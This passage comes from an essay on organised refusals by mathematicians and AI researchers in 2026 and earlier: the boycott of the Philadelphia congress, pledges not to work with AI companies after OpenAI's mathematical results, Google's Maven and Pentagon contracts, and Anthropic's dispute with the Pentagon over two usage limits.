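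The German society took the opposite view. DMV (2026) told its members that it could support American colleagues better by attending than by staying away. It also planned an information stand. The American and European societies, which had opposed meeting in St Petersburg, supported meeting in Philadelphia.

On 15 March Aougab and Ila Varma of the University of Toronto launched a petition, *Move the 2026 ICM out of the United States* (2026). Its signers asked the union to move the congress and promised not to take part if it stayed. They cited the suspension of visa processing for 75 countries, violence by immigration officers, and American attacks on Venezuela and Iran. About 1,500 mathematicians signed within ten days. By 9 April more than 2,100 people from 75 countries had signed, according to Times Higher Education's *Thousands of mathematicians to boycott US Fields Medal event* (2026).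 The total eventually passed 2,600.

The petition's strongest argument was the precedent of 2022. In Scientific American's *Why mathematicians are boycotting their biggest conference* (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University, who had introduced the Notices discussion of Snowden's disclosures, said that the union was applying a double standard. A relevant difference was that the Russian government had co-organised and financed the St Petersburg congress, whereas the main partner in Philadelphia was a private charity, the Simons Foundation. The National Science Foundation did pay for some travel grants.

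But this difference does not answer the complaint about access, because someone whose country is on the visa list cannot attend regardless of who pays for the hall. *Move the 2026 ICM out of the United States* (Science for the People, 2026) reports that the registration site blocked Iranian internet addresses, and that an Iranian mathematician who asked in October 2025 to take part online received no help.

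Some critics objected that President Trump did not care about science. The organisers answered that they did not expect to hurt his government on their own, but that mathematicians should play a small part in a wider resistance. Others warned that few countries could afford to host a congress and that the union could not keep ruling them out. The organisers proposed that societies in rich countries help pay for congresses elsewhere, and they thought the 2026 congress could be held online if necessary.

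On 30 March the International Mathematical Union (2026) declined to move the congress. It said that meeting in person in Philadelphia was especially important while international science faced serious challenges, and it promised recordings of the sessions. Jonathan Block, a local organiser at the University of Pennsylvania, told Billy Penn (2026), a Philadelphia news site, that a successful congress would serve the protesters' political aims better than a boycott.

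Some mathematicians had also called for a boycott of the 1950 congress in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because colleagues with suspected communist sympathies could not get visas. The French mathematicians threatened to stay at home as a group if the State Department refused a visa to Jacques Hadamard, who was 84, and he received one shortly before the congress opened. The State Department could meet that demand quickly on its own. In 2026 the union could not issue visas, and it would have had to move thousands of people in four months.

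### Who came

Official attendance in Philadelphia was 3,170, according to the International Mathematical Union's *IMU News 138* (2026). Organisers had hoped for 5,000 to 6,000, but only about 1,800 people had registered by mid-April. Billy Penn put attendance at the previous few in-person congresses at 3,000 to 4,500, so Philadelphia was at the low end of the normal range. Scientific American's figure of 10,506 for Rio de Janeiro in 2018 presumably includes members of the public. Grants helped nearly a quarter of the Philadelphia participants attend. The organisers paid all the costs of 443 people from developing countries, and the American Mathematical Society gave travel grants to 285 Americans.

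Attendance was at least 1,800 below what the organisers had hoped for, but that shortfall does not show how many people boycotted the congress. The organisers may have hoped for too many, and the visa rules kept out people who wanted to come. A spokesman for the congress admitted to The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *The ‘Olympics of Math’ is in Philly for the first time ever* (2026), that some people had trouble travelling. Others stayed away because they feared American immigration officers, and would have done so without a petition.

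According to IHES, a joint stand called Math In France still represented French mathematics at the congress, with money from a bank and two investment firms. The American friends of IHES, the institute that Grothendieck left in 1970 over military funding, handled the logistics. The French society congratulated all the invited speakers, and its president, Isabelle Gallagher, had signed the petition. The society made its disapproval public by giving up its own stand, but it did not ask its members to stay at home.

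The petitioners failed in their main aim of moving the congress. Aougab told Billy Penn that people in countries such as Iran and Cuba had written to say they felt seen, and that conversations had begun that would not have happened otherwise. In July the union's General Assembly passed a resolution against artificial restrictions on contacts between mathematicians from different countries, including restrictions on access to conferences. The resolution did not name the United States, and its wording could apply to academic boycotts as easily as to visa bans. The 2030 congress will be in Glasgow.

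### Signing a pledge and keeping it

People who signed the Elsevier boycott had to decide whether to keep to it with every paper they wrote, and their publication lists show where they published. Those who signed the boycott of the congress in Philadelphia had to decide only once, and the congress has a list of who attended. The police boycott is much harder to check, because few signers would ever have been asked to help the police and consulting contracts are usually private. Pledges not to work for the NSA or, since 2026, for AI companies are similarly hard to check.

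This hardly matters to the Just Mathematics Collective, since a signature succeeds if colleagues read it and think again about police contracts. But a boycott meant to deprive someone of something depends on how many signers would otherwise have taken part and how many of those stayed away, and signature counts don't measure either. Both numbers fell short in Philadelphia. Billy Penn reported that some signers had never planned to go and that others were apparently coming anyway.

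The petition's 2,600 signatures may have kept about 320 people away from Philadelphia, a tenth of the number who came. This estimate assumes that one signer in five would otherwise have gone, which is only a guess, and that 62 per cent of those kept their word, the same share as among publishing signers in the Elsevier study. Comparing the petition's public list of names with the list of participants could replace the second assumption with a count.

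## Mathematicians who refuse to work for AI companies, 2026

While mathematicians were arguing about Philadelphia, AI companies were solving problems that some mathematicians had worked on for decades. That autumn about a thousand mathematicians pledged not to work with the companies, while nine prominent ones agreed to advise them. Both groups objected mainly to the harm the companies were doing to mathematics, and secondarily to war, surveillance and other harms to society, so the parallel with refusing to work for the NSA is partial.

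### The proofs and the complaints

In May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's prediction about how often the same distance can recur among points in the plane. A model that OpenAI had not released found the disproof. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that settled or greatly advanced long-standing problems. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water always have smooth solutions.

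Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on the same problem for a year with help from AI agents. Peter Woit, who had earlier criticised the AMS over the NSA, examined OpenAI's account of the timing in *A Modest Proposal* (2026). He reported that the company began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about Alpöge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumour came from the internet, but Woit could find no trace of one online that early. OpenAI then spent an estimated $10 million or more on the problem. A colleague who commented on Woit's post said Buckmaster and Alpöge went without sleep to finish their own papers, on the related equations for frictionless fluids. Other commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's unfinished work.

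Woit proposed that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science: anyone who gets a result with AI agents should publish how they did it, including the prompts, the training data and the dates. One commenter objected that a proof a computer can check is already easier to verify than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors to document their inspiration. This is a fair answer to doubts about whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't resolve disputes over credit, because people can still argue about where the idea for a correct proof came from.

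Many mathematicians also complained that they could not learn much from the proofs. Companies often supply them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that such proofs are long and pedantic, and the mathematician David Bessis asked who would have any incentive to make sense of them once the announcement had gone viral. Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet.

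Joshua Grochow of the University of Colorado Boulder thought AI companies were using mathematics as a sales pitch. He told Allison (2026), in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, that they wanted people to conclude that a model that could solve mathematics could solve anything. In 1987 Thurston suspected that the Pentagon was paying for mathematicians' good name rather than their theorems. OpenAI, by contrast, could advertise with the theorems themselves without a mathematician's permission.

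### The Leiden Declaration and the Fields medallists

The first organised response came before most of these announcements. On 2 June Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), a working group of sixteen that grew out of a conference in the Netherlands, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They asked mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for the correctness of their papers, and find and credit the people whose ideas a model has reused. They wanted professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication rather than accept press releases in its place, and funders to support research laboratories independent of industry. They advised individuals to weigh the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration,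 and 4,445 people had signed it by late November.

On 11 September, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published their own statement. According to Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they wrote it after a week of discussion and thought the matter too urgent to consult colleagues as widely as the Leiden group had. A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), sets out their argument. Mathematicians value a famous problem mainly because whoever solves it has usually found a new idea, which others then explain, simplify and eventually teach to students. Solving problems is therefore a proxy for understanding, and a company that treats the number of solved problems as a score can raise it without anybody understanding more. The medallists also complained that companies announced results too hastily to credit earlier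 work, and argued that students need problems to work on if they are to become researchers. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

Terence Tao's signature was a particular setback for OpenAI because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in one of the company's promotional videos a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement" and lamented that companies were racing to build powerful systems regardless of their value to society.

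Not everyone agreed with the medallists. Timothy Gowers, who started the Elsevier boycott and had helped to verify one of OpenAI's proofs, did not sign. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in the Proofs and Prompts blog post *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He cited the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. The comparison is weaker than it looks because specialists understood the parts of that proof as they wrote them, whereas AI companies could now publish proofs that nobody understood.

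### The Association for Human Mathematics

A day after the medallists' statement, Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) announced an organisation whose members would refuse to work with the companies. Its founders had started organising before the Navier-Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians increasingly saw their relationship with AI companies as "both harmful and short-sighted". Anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upwards can join free of charge, and the list of members is public. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Membership commitment* has two compulsory pledges and an optional third:

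- Members do not work with commercial AI companies "by providing technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".
- Members do not publish mathematical texts that AI models have generated, including papers, referee reports, lecture notes and books.
- Members who join the "AI-free caucus" also do not use AI models in research, for example to find proofs or explore examples.

The first pledge covers much more than jobs. A member could not give a company unpaid advice or appear in its videos, as Tao had done. But the pledge cannot keep members' mathematics away from the companies, which train their models on published papers. Norbert Wiener tried to deal with a similar problem in 1947 by promising not to publish work that might do damage in military hands. The Association's members promise only to write their publications themselves. The Leiden group wanted publishers to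 let authors opt out of having their work used for training, which would address the problem more directly if companies complied.

The Association had 808 members in early October, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, including 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). The caucus's share stayed at about two thirds. Membership grew fast, but was still only about an eighth of the number who endorsed the medallists' statement, which did not commit them to give anything up.

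This share is surprisingly high, since the third pledge probably requires members to give up the most in their daily work. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, told Allison that he was both relieved and disconcerted when Anthropic's model Claude took half an hour to solve a problem that had stumped him. Some mathematicians don't want that kind of help. The University of Edinburgh quoted a supporter of the Leiden Declaration who compared his ideas to children, who need years of nurturing, and said he would not want AI to educate either. People who feel this way may give up little by joining the caucus. Psychologists checked whether people kept their pledges in the Elsevier boycott, but nobody has done the same for the caucus, and a ban on AI-written text would be hard to check.

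The Association for Human Mathematics says its purpose is first to protect mathematics "as a human endeavor" and keep it independent of corporate interests. It then mentions the AI industry's effects on society, the economy and the environment, and adds, "we strive not to be complicit". Mathematicians who refused to work with the NSA after Snowden objected mainly to what the agency did to people outside the profession. The Association has more in common with the Elsevier boycott, in which academics objected to how a company treated their own work.

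The Leiden group did more to connect mathematics with war and surveillance. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate and check a practically unlimited number of problems and use the results to train a model. Companies hope that the skills a model learns from proving theorems will carry over to general reasoning. They sell general-purpose models, some for warfare or mass surveillance. If this is right, a mathematician who helps a company improve its theorem prover may also be improving a military product.

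The weakest step in this argument is from theorems to reasoning in general, which the Leiden group itself called an assumption. The companies seem to believe it, though. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that corporate interest in mathematics came from the idea that its precision is part of the key to general intelligence. Even so, theorem provers are much less closely linked to any particular weapon than factoring is to codebreaking.

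### The mathematicians who chose to advise

The medallists' statement prompted OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the nine members on 21 September. They included Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten, Martin Hairer, and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. AGMAI accepts no payment, publishes its recommendations and has no power over what any company does. Its first task was urgent because OpenAI had said that an internal model had produced many significant results, and the company needed advice on how to release them.

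Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, gave four reasons for joining. He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain about companies publishing badly if they refused to tell them how to publish properly. He also thought it made no sense to ignore the companies when AI was already changing research. He believed that turning OpenAI down without talking to it would let the company portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Finally, he had signed the medallists' statement, which called on the companies to address these problems, and thought it would be hypocritical to pass up the first chance to talk to one.

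Hairer accepted much of the case against joining. He agreed that nine people could not represent the range of opinion in mathematics and that the companies could ignore their advice, and he expected the companies to spin whatever the group said for publicity. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising was useful at all. He wrote that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared about those standards. He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organising themselves. The Association's first pledge, which bars consultation, seems to keep its members out of the group.

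On 29 September the group published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 survey replies. It began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest was advice for companies that did so anyway. A mathematician who fully understood a proof should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody understood the proof, the company should meet a list of technical standards and pay for the work of understanding it. Existing non-profit institutions, rather than the company or the advisers, should decide how to spend the money.

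The group was also concerned about a scientific world divided into ranks by access to powerful models, according to Alonso (2026) in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*. Capucci (2026) approved of the group's recommendations, especially the point that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models than by solving problems themselves.

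### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the files, so the advice can be compared with what OpenAI did.

| What the advisers asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders cannot use | Continued, saying that the tests help it develop tools for science |
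| Credit earlier work and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while looking for alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning | Did so for 10 results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
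| Supply computer-checkable proofs where possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent |
| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics, which put the number of problems tried at about 4,000 |
| Pay for efforts to understand the results, through non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI ignored the request that mattered most to the advisers and partly followed several of the others. Its most useful disclosure was probably the number of problems tried, which implies a success rate of about 9 per cent. An earlier announcement had given 45 per cent, perhaps for a different set of problems. The 10 sets of prompts OpenAI released were much less useful, because outsiders could not tell how much guidance people had given the model on the other 362 problems.

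One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously ruled them out of a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI had also supplied a Lean proof of the result. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought the result was "complete science fiction".

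The release also confirmed some of the complaints. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, although Leech and colleagues considered repairs normal in advanced mathematics. A 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions relied on two other new papers from the same release, so readers had to work through all three. The zeta function paper's stated contribution was a way to make two existing methods compatible, which gives the inventors of those methods a strong claim to credit. Roman Sauer, writing in the same collection of reactions as Santens, recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned rather than aggrieved and called the solutions "deeply creative".

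The next day the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) described the release as "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The Association pointed out that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from an advisory group whose first request it had ignored. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

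The Association was right about the first request, and Hairer had predicted that companies would use the group for publicity. But its accusation of "total disregard" for the norms of research went too far, since OpenAI had met some of the group's technical standards. The Association also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics. That rejection is hard to defend if advancing mathematics includes proving important theorems, and mathematicians were building on the zeta function result within days. It makes more sense if progress means human understanding, which the release had hardly begun to provide.

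Mathematicians could not have prevented the release by refusing to work. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, without a mathematician working on each one.

### Company practice, journals and hiring since October

On 26 October OpenAI released three more results, including one that settled the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and another that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. This time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organised groups to study the results and advised on how to release each one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still had to turn into understanding. This was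 a real concession to the medallists' argument, and it also created work for which OpenAI needs mathematicians. If enough specialists in a field took the Association's first pledge, the company would struggle to find shepherds there, but a thousand members spread across all of mathematics are probably too few.

OpenAI is also paying for a programme at the Simons Foundation, which is closer to the advisers' idea of using outside non-profits. On 16 November OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced an expansion of free ChatGPT access to as many as 200,000 researchers. The critics can claim little credit for the expansion, because the scheme began in July and OpenAI had already promised 100,000 places by August. The scheme also did not meet their main demand on access, because it offers ChatGPT Plus, a standard subscription, rather than the company's unreleased models.

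The clearest effect of the protests came earlier, when the medallists' statement led OpenAI to seek advice. Without the statement, the company might still have published the 372 solutions in October, but probably with fewer details about how it had obtained them. The Association's effect is less clear. It may have helped the advisers, because a company facing a boycott has more reason to listen to the mathematicians who are still willing to talk, but there is no direct evidence of this.

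Journals and universities have been slower to act. Many journals already had guidelines on disclosing the use of AI before the Leiden Declaration. The Association set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy, but by late October they had not yet presented their proposals. Actu Alt Plus noted that joining the Association is a public signature rather than a rule of any journal or university. A department that wanted to hire only people who write their own papers would also need a way to check that they do.

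The companies have continued to attract mathematicians. In April Quanta Magazine reported that some were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. The Leiden group acknowledged the appeal of well-paid, interesting work when universities were short of money and academic jobs were insecure. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in Philadelphia in late July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, which one professor, speaking to Allison off the record, called "a dick move".

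Tsimerman had written at length about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and said he would work on OpenAI's safety team. His decision resembles the case for reforming the NSA from inside, except that he would be working on the danger that worries him rather than trying to influence it from another job. A mathematician who shares his fear could also conclude that nobody should help such a company. There is no public count of how many mathematicians have joined AI companies or turned them down since September.

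## AI researchers who refuse military and surveillance work, 2018 to 2026

Most of the AI researchers who have objected to military and surveillance work since 2018 were employed by the company doing it, whereas few of the mathematicians who joined the Association for Human Mathematics had ever worked for the companies they promised to avoid. Norbert Wiener could refuse to give Boeing a paper and keep his post at MIT, but these researchers were opposing their own managers. Their threat to leave also put more pressure on the companies, which were competing for a small number of experts.

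### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied image-recognition software. When employees found out in early 2018, they wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract. Managers answered that the software only flagged images for people to review.

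About 4,000 employees signed and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google's parent company then had about 85,000 staff, so roughly one in twenty signed. The contract was worth a few million dollars, but leaked e-mails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been less than 0.2 per cent of the company's revenue.

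In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract expire the following March. Days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" but allowed other work for armed forces. That October Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

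Google did what its staff had asked, but the drone programme continued because Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military, took over Google's role. The Pentagon has since made Maven one of its core systems.

### The boycott of KAIST

That same spring, KAIST, one of South Korea's leading technical universities, responded much faster to AI researchers outside the university. In February 2018 it had opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer. The centre's plans included software for command decisions, steering undersea drones and tracking objects.

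On 4 April Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, published a letter from more than 50 colleagues in some 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly gave that assurance, and the signers called off the boycott on 9 April.

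KAIST gave up little by making the promise. Shin said that the university had never intended to build such weapons. The centre stayed open, and nobody outside could inspect its work. But the signers had asked for something one person could quickly grant, and unlike the mathematicians who boycotted police work in 2020, they had said exactly what would end their boycott.

### What AI professionals thought of defence work

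The protesters' views may not have been typical of the field. In 2020 CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 American AI professionals' views on Pentagon projects. About 38 per cent felt positive about working on them, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do advanced research on hard problems, and the most popular projects were humanitarian ones.

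With 160 people, the margin of error on the 38 per cent would be about seven or eight points even if the sample were random. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the Maven protesters spoke for a silent majority. It also suggests that many people who disliked such work did not sign letters about it.

The answers also depend on the work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and others surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, who overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to military logistics. Both surveys took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, either of which may have changed people's minds.

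### Google's return, and the campaign at Microsoft

In December 2022 Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He also said the company still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks.

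This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments. But it let managers decide case by case, often about projects that employees knew nothing about, replacing a rule that employees could check. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work.

Protest inside Google had also become harder. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, quotes Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven and who shares the reporter's surname. She said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. In April 2024, after sit-ins against a cloud contract that Google and Amazon held with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, and kept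 the contract.

Microsoft's employees had more success. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Staff had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of the protesters. In September the company cut off some of the unit's services. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, a paper on AI researchers and weapons, credit the campaign with helping to force the change. The Guardian's report probably did more, since Microsoft opened a review after it was published. Microsoft also did not need a new policy to act, because its terms already barred mass surveillance of civilians.

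### Anthropic's two conditions

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the broader right that autumn. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

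The company's objection was therefore much narrower than that of the Maven protesters, who wanted no part in the business of war. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Legal experts told Fortune that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life, so a "lawful" use could still be what most people would call mass surveillance.

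The government mainly argued that elected officials, bound by law, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or a computer program, and that suppliers should not add their own limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

Officials also feared depending on software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's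 president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode gave the department "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might shut off its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the court's opinion at length. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

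In court that May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, added that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This fear is reasonable, because a company that can set two conditions this year can set a third next year, after the military has built its systems around the product.

All of these are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never denied the Pentagon's right to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. But Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Congress created that label to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

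Amodei replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

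Critics found it absurd to call a company both a danger and indispensable. The two threats are less contradictory than they look, because a department can need a product and distrust its maker. A fear of sabotage is harder to reconcile with press reports, cited in the court's order, that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, by April.

### The letters from rivals' staff

About 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter that February supporting Anthropic's position. In March employees of both companies filed a brief on Anthropic's side in a personal capacity, since their employers were competing for the same contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces the docket, which includes the brief.

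OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. It announced limits on domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but critics doubted it could enforce them. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A lawyer who compared the published terms for Fortune thought OpenAI's agreement seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's later agreement did not.

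### The researcher who tried to stop Google's deal

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to make Google refuse too. By his own account, he decided that Google would ignore another mass petition and would not miss a hundred ordinary engineers, but might listen to one person it could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its main AI project, Gemini. In 2018, Dean and more than 5,000 others had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

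Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a letter asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's two lines. Many of the signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, not only Americans, but they left this out of the main text to improve their chances. Turner later regretted the omission. Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic, a rare public break with Google's silence, and met Turner for lunch in March.

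Turner had also written a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Under the proposal, Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and would not sift bulk data to build profiles of people not already under investigation. Seven senior staff would review military contracts. Management could overrule them but would have to report any such decisions to all AI employees once a year. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment of it.

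He also looked for support outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, to speak up for Anthropic. Russell told the audience that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he chairs, would probably poll its members on the question. The poll never took place. According to Turner, an officer of the association said first that it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline, and later that Anthropic had already made its own statement. Lack of time was a fair excuse at first, because the deadline came three days after the ultimatum and the American Mathematical Society had taken about a year to vote on Star Wars money. But two more months passed before Google signed.

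Some Pentagon officials did hesitate over Google. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that they remembered its withdrawal from Maven after the 2018 protest, had noticed its employees' names on the brief, and worried that it might back out again.

### The deal Google signed

On 27 April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, a broader demand than Anthropic's two conditions. They argued that Google could not see or stop what anyone did with its models on classified networks, which have no connection to the internet, and so could not enforce a clause against autonomous weapons or surveillance. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

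That week news broke that Google had signed a contract anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract says that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google has no veto and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

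| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff opposed | One contract, for analysing drone video | All classified military work |
| Signatures | About 4,000, one employee in 20 | More than 580 at first, one in 300; about 1,000 by May |
| Known resignations | At least 12 | 2 |
| Money at stake for Google | A few million dollars at first | A share of a market worth tens of billions |
| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google signed |

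Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried legal and business risks, which Anthropic's recent experience had shown to be large. Google still kept some limits. In February it had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

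Turner resigned and did not take a job at a rival. He knew of only one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google. Turner argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge should explain why staying is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or leave. The best reply from those who stay is that Gemini is not a weapon and that they can influence the next decision. Turner answers that their influence won no binding terms in this deal. His answer is fair, judging by the published terms, but nobody outside Google knows what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai, or whether the contract would have been worse without them.

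### The two rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won the first case and lost the second.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
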